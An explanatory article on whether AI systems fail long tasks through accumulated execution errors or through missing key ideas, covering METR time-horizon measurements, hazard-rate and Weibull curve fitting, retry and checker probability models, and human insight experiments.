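# Long tasks made of easy steps and tasks that need a rare insight: two kinds of difficulty for AI systems

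## Two reasons a task can take a skilled person many hours

Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task. Since 2025 it has become a common measure of how difficult a task is for an AI system. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the system on the same set, and see how long the tasks get before the system starts to fail.

A task can take a skilled person many hours because it has many easy steps or because it needs a rare insight. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours moving a company's records into a new database. The engineer knows how to make each of the few hundred changes, but needs the whole day to make them all without a mistake. Now suppose a mathematician also spends eight hours on a proof. Nothing works for the first seven hours, then the mathematician thinks of an unusual substitution and writes out the proof in the last hour.

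A routine step is one the solver already knows how to do and nearly always gets right. An insight step needs an idea that the solver is unlikely to reach with procedures it already knows. Execution means correctly carrying out a known plan, not finding one. Almost all of the engineer's work is execution, while most of the mathematician's is finding the plan. An AI system that fails at the database job needs to make fewer mistakes. A system that fails at the proof may be making no mistakes, in which case more care won't help. Most real jobs contain both routine and insight steps, which is a large part of why the two kinds of difficulty are hard to tell apart in data.

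### What the clock measures

The best-known version of the measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks that ran from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to rewriting a trading simulator so that it runs much faster on a graphics card (eight hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, an average that one very slow person can't dominate. They then fitted a curve for each AI system:

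chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human completion time of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The horizon doesn't depend on the AI's own running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

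That formula represents the task by a single number, t, so the database job and the proof would get the same predicted chance of success. Kwa and colleagues treat completion time only as a proxy for difficulty, and report that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models.

This was partly deliberate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and that solving a separable differential equation takes about as long for someone who can do it, yet the second seems harder. Rein answered that the measure tries to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already ranked problems by how few people could solve them, and models looked brilliant on that scale while still failing at ordinary tasks. He wanted something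 closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this was "problematic and mushy".

So the designers meant the time measurements to reflect execution, but they do so only partly. Timing experts excludes the years they spent learning their subject but includes the hours they spend stuck. Rein himself mentioned a task in the suite that asks for two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, and he said it depends more on expertise than on serial actions.

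A task's length is also measured only from successful attempts, which affects tasks that need insight more than routine work. If a task depends on one idea, the average leaves out the people who never had it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially where success depends on guessing. They did so anyway because many of their human failures came from boredom, missing expertise, or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early.

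### A large pile and a long chain

The time a person spends on execution combines volume and sequence. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The same goes for searching ten million words of text for a few specific details, since many people (or many parallel calls to an AI) could share the work. METR reserves the word "task" for a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says they measure "serial human labor".

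The rule excludes the obvious cases, but a single task can still take long because of its volume. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares a hundred independent renames in a codebase with a migration that changes the database schema, then the storage layer, then the programming interface, then the client. The renames are more work, but one command might do them all, while each stage of the migration must build on the one before. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ in how many stages they have, how deeply the stages depend on each other, and how hard each stage is, and human completion time doesn't separate these. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, and warned that time horizon may be the wrong metric for video. A person has to watch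 the whole hour even when the question is easy.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured volume and sequence separately for tasks in which an AI agent types commands into a computer terminal. They call the number of operations a task needs its "work", and estimate it by counting the lines of a reference solution. A task's "depth" is the number of turns that must happen one after another because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the output of the last ones. To estimate depth, they set caps of one turn, two, three, and so on up to 80, told the agent the cap, stopped it there, and recorded the smallest cap under which either of two models passed.

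Huang and colleagues sampled 734 supposedly long tasks from six existing datasets and found that most were shallow. Of the machine-generated tasks that their main test model could solve, 94% passed within three turns. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks took a single turn, in which the model wrote every command in advance without reading any output. Without a cap on turns, models took several times as many on the same tasks. The number of turns an agent takes therefore depends as much on its habits as on the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that an agent that spends 50 actions repeatedly failing at one sub-task is failing at a short task.

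On the 105 solved tasks from the two human-curated datasets, deeper tasks had lower pass rates among other models even after Huang and colleagues controlled for work, though the rank correlation was modest (−0.31). The tasks that stood out as hard had a lot of both work and depth, while those with a lot of only one were no harder than average. Only 11 of the 105 tasks needed five turns or more, so these results provide little evidence about really long chains. Depth in this sense also includes some turns that involve a small discovery. On the deep tasks, agents spent turns waiting for slow commands and reading long outputs, but also recovering after an unexpected default setting or a truncated file had misled them.

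### Time spent looking for an idea

The person spends the remaining hours searching. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, notes that a conceptually simple task, such as working through a list, can need many calls to other software, while a conceptually hard task can be solvable in a few steps. Its method addresses the number of steps, not conceptual difficulty.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, argues that hours are probably not a common measure of difficulty for different kinds of tasks. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to traverse the Northwest Passage, but the author thinks there is no coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number, talking a head of state out of a war and discovering the laws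 of electromagnetism are also difficult in different ways.

Neither man is a pure case. Shannon must have done plenty of ordinary algebra, and an Arctic voyage is hardly a string of routine steps. Still, someone who already had Shannon's central idea could skip most of the five years, while someone with a perfect chart of the Passage would still have to sail it. A commenter on the essay proposed a related measure of difficulty, which is the length of the hint needed by a solver that can follow a chain of logic but isn't very clever. The commenter conceded that finding the shortest hint would itself be difficult. But a long routine job would need no hint, however many hours it took, and measuring only the hours misses this difference.

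Another commenter replied that the essay's author had missed the purpose of the time-horizon result. The commenter saw it as an observed trend, much like the scaling laws that relate a language model's size and training to how well it predicts text. Nobody can explain from first principles why models that predict text better also gain so many useful abilities, but they do. METR's forecast is likewise based on statistics rather than a theory of difficulty, so in the commenter's view, showing that hours explain difficulty poorly does not refute it. The essay's author broadly agreed with the comparison but thought the evidence for scaling laws was stronger, and added that it was unclear how much even those laws should constrain expectations about when particular abilities will arrive.

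The reply seems right about prediction. A measure can forecast well without separating the kinds of difficulty, as long as future tasks of a given length contain about as much search and as much routine work as today's. But even a steady trend drawn from tasks that were mostly execution gives little guidance if the tasks people care about next are mostly search. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a set of tasks, and theirs are self-contained software and research problems with automatic scoring.

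### Whose insight?

Whether a step needs insight depends on who attempts it. A contest problem can be very hard for one person and trivial for another who knows the right trick. Peng and colleagues make the same point about software, where a task's difficulty depends on the agent and its information, tools and budgets. They add that a repair that is easy when a failing test points to the fault can be difficult when the only feedback comes at the end. The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR gave some of its own coding issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

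A task that first requires an insight can also become routine for the same person. Psychologists often describe insight as a change in how the solver represents the problem, which changes the moves they consider. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) tested how much such a change helps with later problems. They asked 189 people to think aloud while solving five puzzles each. Every puzzle was a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, and the solver had four minutes to make it true by moving one stick. All five puzzles needed the same kind of move for one group, and a different kind each time for the other.

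After their first success, people in the same-type group solved 83.7% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 44.0% in the different-type group. The same-type group was also about twice as fast, averaging 89.9 seconds against 179.0. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the five types ranged from easy (people solved 80.7% of them) to very hard (19.2%), and a person whose puzzles were all of an easy type was more likely to succeed early and keep succeeding. The difference is still large in a comparison that doesn't depend on a first success. Estimated accuracy in the same-type group rose from 32% on the first puzzle to 75% on the fifth, while in the different-type group it stayed between 32% and 39%.

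What people said fits this. Nasvytis and Fan found that solvers considered about two fewer candidate moves on the puzzle where they first succeeded than on the ones before it. When the puzzle type repeated, they considered even fewer on later puzzles, and some began to name the type. The first success is only a stand-in for insight, since the experimenters didn't ask anyone whether they had felt an "aha". But the pattern is what one would expect if finding an idea once makes later steps of that kind nearly routine (people still missed about one in six) and does little for steps that need another idea.

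How hard a task is for people is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for an AI system. A model trained on thousands of solutions that use a certain trick may easily complete a step that would hold up most professionals for an afternoon. A model can also struggle with a step that is easy for a codebase's maintainers, because it depends on a convention they all know but no one has written down.

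### What people can check

The distinction also matters for how people supervise AI. Much training depends on labels, which are judgements by a person or a program that an answer is right or wrong. People can label short, easy tasks reliably because they can read the whole answer and know what a correct one looks like. Kwa and colleagues have a little evidence on this from those same coding issues. Maintainers who scored attempted solutions by hand took 3.5 minutes each on average and largely agreed with one another (correlations of 88–91%). Contractors, who knew the code less well, took eight minutes, and their correlations were 50–60%. Easier issues were generally much quicker to score. The study used only a handful of issues from a single codebase, so the exact figures don't mean much.

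An AI system that learns from labels on short, easy tasks must extrapolate to do longer or harder ones. Short-to-long transfer means succeeding on longer tasks after training on shorter ones whose steps are equally hard. Easy-to-hard transfer means succeeding on problems that need harder ideas after training only on problems that need easier ones. Many valuable tasks would require both.

Supervisors can often split a long routine job into parts they could label themselves, then check each part separately. An insight can't be split into parts this way. Sometimes this is no obstacle, because a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. Anyone who reads Roman numerals can confirm a solved matchstick puzzle at a glance. Supervision is harder when the supervisor lacks the insight and also can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. A system that manages short-to-long transfer but not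 easy-to-hard transfer could learn the day-long database job from labels on small pieces of it, but those labels wouldn't help it solve such a problem.

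## What probability models predict for long chains and for missing ideas

The engineer's database job is close to a pure chain of easy steps, where one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task has n such steps, the solver gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of completing the task is then

success = pⁿ

A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that to 90%, while keeping it at 1% and doubling the task to 200 steps lowers it to 13%. This compounding of errors makes accuracy on short questions a poor guide to performance on long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark might count as solved once a system scores 99%, yet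 a system with a 1% per-step error rate will on average last only about 100 steps of a million-step task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps H that a solver can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, H is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain how time horizons would grow exponentially if the error rate shrank by the same factor each year. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible tasks ten times longer, though it looks like a tiny gain on a short test.

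### A half-life in human minutes

Nobody knows how many steps most real tasks have, but researchers do have human completion times. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore built the same model with minutes in place of steps. It depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. In Ord's version, every minute that a person would need for the task adds the same small risk that the AI agent fails. If that constant rate is λ, success on a task of length t is

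S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = (ln 2)/λ

The half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, because 2^(−2t/h) is 2^(−t/h) multiplied by itself. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, which is about a third of the half-life. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. An agent with a one-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

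If the hazard rate is constant, dividing a task into smaller ones doesn't change the chance of completing all of it. An hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks in a row, or as a twenty-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. Halving the hazard rate doubles the time horizon at every success rate. Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst's curves for METR's data suggested that the rate falls. The half-life model is still a useful baseline, because a departure from it means at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

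### Waiting for one idea

For the mathematician's proof, the number of steps hardly matters. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of hitting on the missing idea, attempts are independent, and there is a checker, meaning a test, program or person that can tell whether a solution is correct. After m attempts,

success = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If q is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 14 attempts and reaches 90% after 45. The formula doesn't include the length of the written proof or how carefully the solver writes it out.

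Without a checker, those 14 attempts are no better than one, because a solver that picks one of its 14 answers at random is right 5% of the time. A fallible checker limits how reliable the accepted answer can be. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 4.75% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, so just over half of the answers that pass are right, however many attempts it took to get one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, with a fixed solver and a fixed checker, more retries make it more likely that some answer passes but don't make the passing answers more reliable.

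Lorge and Solomon (1955) used the formula in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* to ask why groups solve puzzles more often than individuals. Members might help one another, or a group of four might just have four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. In the experiment they reanalysed, 3 of 21 people working alone solved a river-crossing puzzle. If a group needs only one able member, the formula predicts that 46% of groups of four will succeed. Three of the five groups (60%) did, but with so few groups the difference could easily be chance.

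The chance q also varies between problems, since a solver may know the trick for one and have no way to find the trick for another. Liu and colleagues consider a solver that can never solve a share f of problems and has the same chance q on all the others. The probability that it fails a randomly chosen problem after m attempts is then f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^m, which never falls below f. If the solver can never solve a fifth of the problems and q is 5% on the rest, it solves 41% of the whole set with 14 attempts per problem, and it can't solve more than 80% however many attempts it makes.

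If a set contains many problems with a very small q but none with a q of exactly zero, there is no ceiling, but progress becomes slow. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average over a benchmark can follow a power law, which falls much more slowly, if and only if the distribution of q itself follows a power law near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how many attempts it takes to halve the failure rate. When q is the same for every problem, each halving takes the same number of extra attempts. Under a power law, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by a constant. For example, if the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, each halving requires four times as many.

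Human times should also vary less, relative to their average, on a long chain than on a task that needs one missing idea. In a dissertation on individual and group problem solving, the psychologist James H. Davis modelled a problem as a series of equally difficult stages, each of which a person solves at a constant rate. Total times then follow a gamma distribution, which gets narrower relative to its average as the number of stages grows. If two tasks each take eight hours on average, the standard deviation is 48 minutes for a task with 100 stages and eight hours for a task with one. METR's measure omits this difference in spread because it averages the successful times into one number.

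### Checking the work in parts

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that a solver can do and a checker can check separately. For example, the 100-step chain at 99% per step can be split into ten blocks of ten steps, with a perfect checker after each block and a second try at any block that fails. One try at a block succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. Both tries fail 0.9% of the time, so the solver completes a block with probability 99.1% and all ten with probability 91%.

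A second try at the whole chain raises success from 37% to only 60%. It also takes about 163 steps on average, compared with 110 when only failed blocks are retried, because it repeats the blocks that were already correct. Liu and colleagues explain the advantage of separate retries with two subproblems. A solver may get one right in its first run and the other right in its second, without ever getting both right in the same run. If the solver has a 50% chance on each subproblem, two complete runs give a 44% chance that at least one is entirely correct, while two separate tries at each subproblem give a 56% chance of solving both. Lorge and Solomon had already made this calculation for groups in which different people solve different stages.

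Splitting a task into blocks does not make a single missing idea easier to find. The idea falls in one block, and if the solver has a 5% chance of finding it, two tries give a 9.75% chance whether the solver repeats only that block or the entire task. Repeating only the block takes less work, so the solver may be able to make more attempts, but each still has a 5% chance. If the 100-step chain also needs one such idea, a single attempt at the task succeeds 1.8% of the time. Using checked blocks with two tries each raises the chance of completing the routine part to 91%, but the chance of completing the whole task only to 9%.

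Meyerson and colleagues' system takes a vote on every step of a very long puzzle. They state that the method needs a correct solution to each step to be likely to come up, and no wrong solution to be more likely. A step that needs a missing idea violates that condition. They also assume that someone has already defined the steps. If the hard part is working out how to divide the problem, there are no steps to check yet.

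The checker's own mistakes compound too. Suppose the checker in the ten-block example overlooks a tenth of the bad blocks. Success drops from 91% to 84%, and even unlimited retries would raise it only to 90%. Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on success for N checked steps:

success ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

R is the number of tries allowed at each step, ρ is the largest chance that the checker rejects a try, and α is the largest chance that a passing result is wrong. In the paper's example, a solver has 100 steps and up to 12 tries at each, the checker rejects half of all tries, and one passing result in 5,000 is wrong. The bound is then above 95%. If one passing result in 100 is wrong, the missed errors accumulate and the bound can't exceed 37% however many tries are allowed, which is no better than an unchecked chain whose steps are each 99% reliable.

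### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume independence. The chain formula also assumes that the solver never recovers from a mistake and that all steps are equally hard.

Mistakes may cluster in particular runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs are flawless and the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent completes 100 steps in 57% of runs instead of 37%. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. If the first mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning lowers average step accuracy but not the number of completed tasks, because it only adds mistakes to runs that have already failed. It matters more when a task tolerates a few mistakes or the agent could otherwise repair them. Attempts at finding an idea aren't independent either if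 the solver keeps returning to the same wrong approach, and then 14 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

Recovering from errors makes long tasks much easier than the formula implies. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes the 100-step chain 90% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses a richer model, a Markov chain, in which an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure. Such a model can include a path from an error back to normal work, and the simple chain is the special case with no such path.

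Steps may get harder as a task goes on, for example because the agent has more text to keep track of. If the error rate starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.01 at each step, it reaches 2.7% by the hundredth step, and the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time, compared with 37% if the error rate stays at 1%. One step may also be far harder than the rest. A task with 99 steps at 99.9% and one step at 40% succeeds 36% of the time, almost as often as 100 steps at 99%, so the overall success rate isn't enough to tell whether a single step causes most of the failures.

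### Why success by task length is not enough

Plotting success against task length may not tell the explanations apart. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark give an agent a 90% chance of success per hour of length, and the other half give it a 10% chance, with a constant hazard rate within each half. Average success on one-hour tasks is 50%. If the whole set had a one-hour half-life, success on two-hour tasks would be 25%, but it is actually (81% + 1%)/2 = 41%. At four hours it is 33%, compared with the 6% that a one-hour half-life would predict.

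In this example, the agent fails almost all of the harder tasks once they are two hours long, so nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier tasks, where the hazard rate was low from the start. From the averages alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because the agent gets better at catching its mistakes after the first hour. Ord warned about this possibility in the original half-life paper.

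*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem arises whenever the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less. Such a curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, with different rates for different tasks. It could also come from tasks with rising hazard rates, if the tasks differ enough from one another. For a slope of 0.8, Zhao gives three sets of tasks, one with falling hazard rates, one with constant rates and one with rising rates, that produce exactly the same curve, so testing more tasks of the same sort wouldn't distinguish between them. In Zhao's model, only a slope above 1 settles the direction, because it requires a rising hazard rate.

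The logistic curve can also be derived without assuming that tasks consist of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online comment, treats an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If the task's strength is the time t a human needs to complete it, and the agent's strength is its time horizon h, the agent's chance of success is h/(h + t), or 33% when t is twice h. According to the comment, this account explains the data about as well as a constant hazard rate does.

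Even a constant hazard rate wouldn't show that routine steps cause the failures. Suppose tasks need one new idea for every hour of length, and the agent finds each idea half the time. Success is then 50% at one hour and 25% at two, which matches the half-life curve. Ord took the good fit of that curve as indirect evidence that a task is a series of subtasks, all of which must succeed, but those subtasks could be routine steps or new ideas.

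Running an agent repeatedly on the same task recovers some of the missing information. When the hazard rate is constant, succeeding in two runs of a one-hour task is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the benchmark with two kinds of task, the chance of either is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41%. In Zhao's model, an agent is more likely to pass a one-hour task twice in two runs than to pass a two-hour task once if the hazard rate rises within tasks, and less likely if it falls. This comparison requires the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length. It also requires a two-hour task to behave like a one-hour task that continues, which ordinary benchmarks can't test because they never contain the same task at two lengths.

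### Five tests

Researchers need experiments that change the task, the number of attempts or the help a solver gets to tell the two kinds of difficulty apart. The table gives predictions for three sets of tasks, and the solver's overall success rate is 37% on each set. One set consists of routine chains of 100 steps, and the solver has a 99% chance of getting each step right. Each task in the other two sets needs one idea, and its routine steps never fail. In one of these sets, finding the idea is a matter of luck, and the solver has a 37% chance of finding it on every task. In the other, the idea is either known or out of reach, so the solver always finds it on 37% of the tasks and never on the rest.

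| | Routine chain | Idea a matter of luck | Idea known or out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 100 more routine steps | 13% | 37% | 37% |
| Two runs of a task both succeed | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Two tries at the whole task, with a checker | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| Ten checked blocks, two tries each | 91% | 60% | 37% |
| Solver told the idea | 37% | 100% | 100% |

If the added steps are as easy as the original ones, lengthening a task lowers the chance of success only when the task is a chain of routine steps. Comparisons of existing short and long tasks rarely meet this condition, because a longer project usually needs more ideas as well as more work.

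How much success rates vary among tasks of equal length shows whether a solver has a similar chance on all of them or finds some easy and others impossible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when METR ran an AI system several times on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent, with a chance of success set by the task's length. Something besides length therefore matters, but it needn't be insight. Routine tasks can differ in their error rates, and a system that makes the same mistake every time will fail every run.

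Gains from retries don't show whether a task is a routine chain or needs an idea that the solver finds by luck. If the solver succeeds 37% of the time on each kind of task, a second try and a checker raise its success rate to 60% on both. Retries do show when an idea is out of reach, because the success rate then stops rising however many attempts the solver makes. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because it could come from a mixture of problems with different chances of success.

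Splitting a task into parts helps most when the task is a long chain of routine steps. To separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of retrying, researchers must compare the split task with the same number of tries at the whole task. They must also split the task without giving away the idea it requires, since a mathematician who breaks a proof into the right lemmas may have already done the difficult part.

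The most direct test is to tell the solver the key idea, and Lorge and Solomon proposed a version of this in 1955. In their river-crossing puzzle, three couples have a boat that holds three people, only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present. The solver has to realise that the boat should carry just one couple, even though it has room for a third person. They compared the remaining steps to "repetitious knitting". Thirteen of the 21 people working alone got the first move wrong. Lorge and Solomon suggested giving people who fail at the first stage its solution, then seeing whether they can finish. Those who finish had lacked only the idea, while those who still fail also have trouble with the remaining steps. The hint must supply only the idea, because a hint that also shortens the chain would help a solver whose only problem was execution.

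## What success rates on human-timed tasks show

METR has published the best-known record of AI agents and timed professionals attempting the same tasks. By early 2026 it covered 228 tasks. Most come from a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks that take a skilled person between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 are single-step questions that a software developer answers in seconds, and five are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure. For the original, smaller set of tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task.

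Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. In the original data, a linear fit to the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But agents could do worse on longer tasks because those tasks have more steps, because they need more ideas, or both.

Kwa and colleagues mostly attributed the growth in horizons to better execution. They thought newer models were more reliable, adapted better to their mistakes, reasoned better and used tools more skilfully. They also read transcripts of 63 failed runs, 31 by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed (12 runs), which o1 did only twice. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, and most of the rest came from bad planning or faulty reasoning.

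These categories don't separate the two kinds of difficulty very well. An agent may give up early because it is careless about finishing or because it has run out of ideas, and the transcript would go into the same category either way. The two sets of failures also come from different tasks, since o1 solved many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed.

### A horizon of one working week

The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period and has grown faster since. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

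The intervals became so wide because there were fewer and fewer tasks that the models failed. None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and few take nearly that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR published newer results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling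 every 3.6 months.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a research note from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When there is no usable human time, which is more common for long tasks, an expert guesses the length, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

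### The dispute over the curve

A horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Researchers have also looked at the curve's shape for evidence of why agents fail. If long tasks are chains of routine steps with the same error rate at every step, the success rate should fall exponentially with length.

In May 2025 Ord fitted that exponential curve to Kwa and colleagues' data. It fitted better than METR's logistic curve for some models and worse for others, and about as well overall. Ord preferred it because it was simpler, with one parameter to fit instead of two. It also predicted that the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, which he could check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four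 to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with the curve's prediction of about three times.

The human data looked different from the start. People succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but he pointed out that the human curve pools people of different abilities.

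In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive, adds a shape parameter k to the half-life model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Here h is still the 50% horizon. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the half-life model. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, and an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

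Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord in February to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The better fit mattered less to him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Hamilton's estimates for leading models ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the human value was about 0.37. Ord put the typical AI value at about 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed as models improved. Instead, their hazard rates had fallen together at all task lengths.

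The table shows how much these values matter. Its logistic column uses a slope that makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
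| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

If a person and an AI agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the logistic curve are almost the same around the horizon, where most of the useful data lie, so the data barely favour either. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. METR later tested a dozen or so curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull did about as well as the usual logistic, and the best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. But the choice of curve matters a great deal at high reliability. Ord noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only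 a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and the data can't show which is right.

Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions by allowing a curved relation between time and difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every task is made of the same kind of routine step, because a 30-minute task would then carry fifteen times the risk of failure of a 2-minute one.

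### Why the shape doesn't reveal the cause

METR's success rates record whether a run succeeded, but not when it went wrong. The curves fitted to them compare success on one-hour tasks with success on different, longer tasks, so they don't measure whether an agent's hazard rate falls between the first hour of a task and the second. A k below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that agents recover from mistakes, or that they rarely fail a task once they have understood it.

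A k below 1 could therefore come from the mixture of easier and harder tasks that Ord had warned about. According to Zhao, the question stays open if the slope is 1 or less. That holds here, since an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a slope between about 0.8 and 1.

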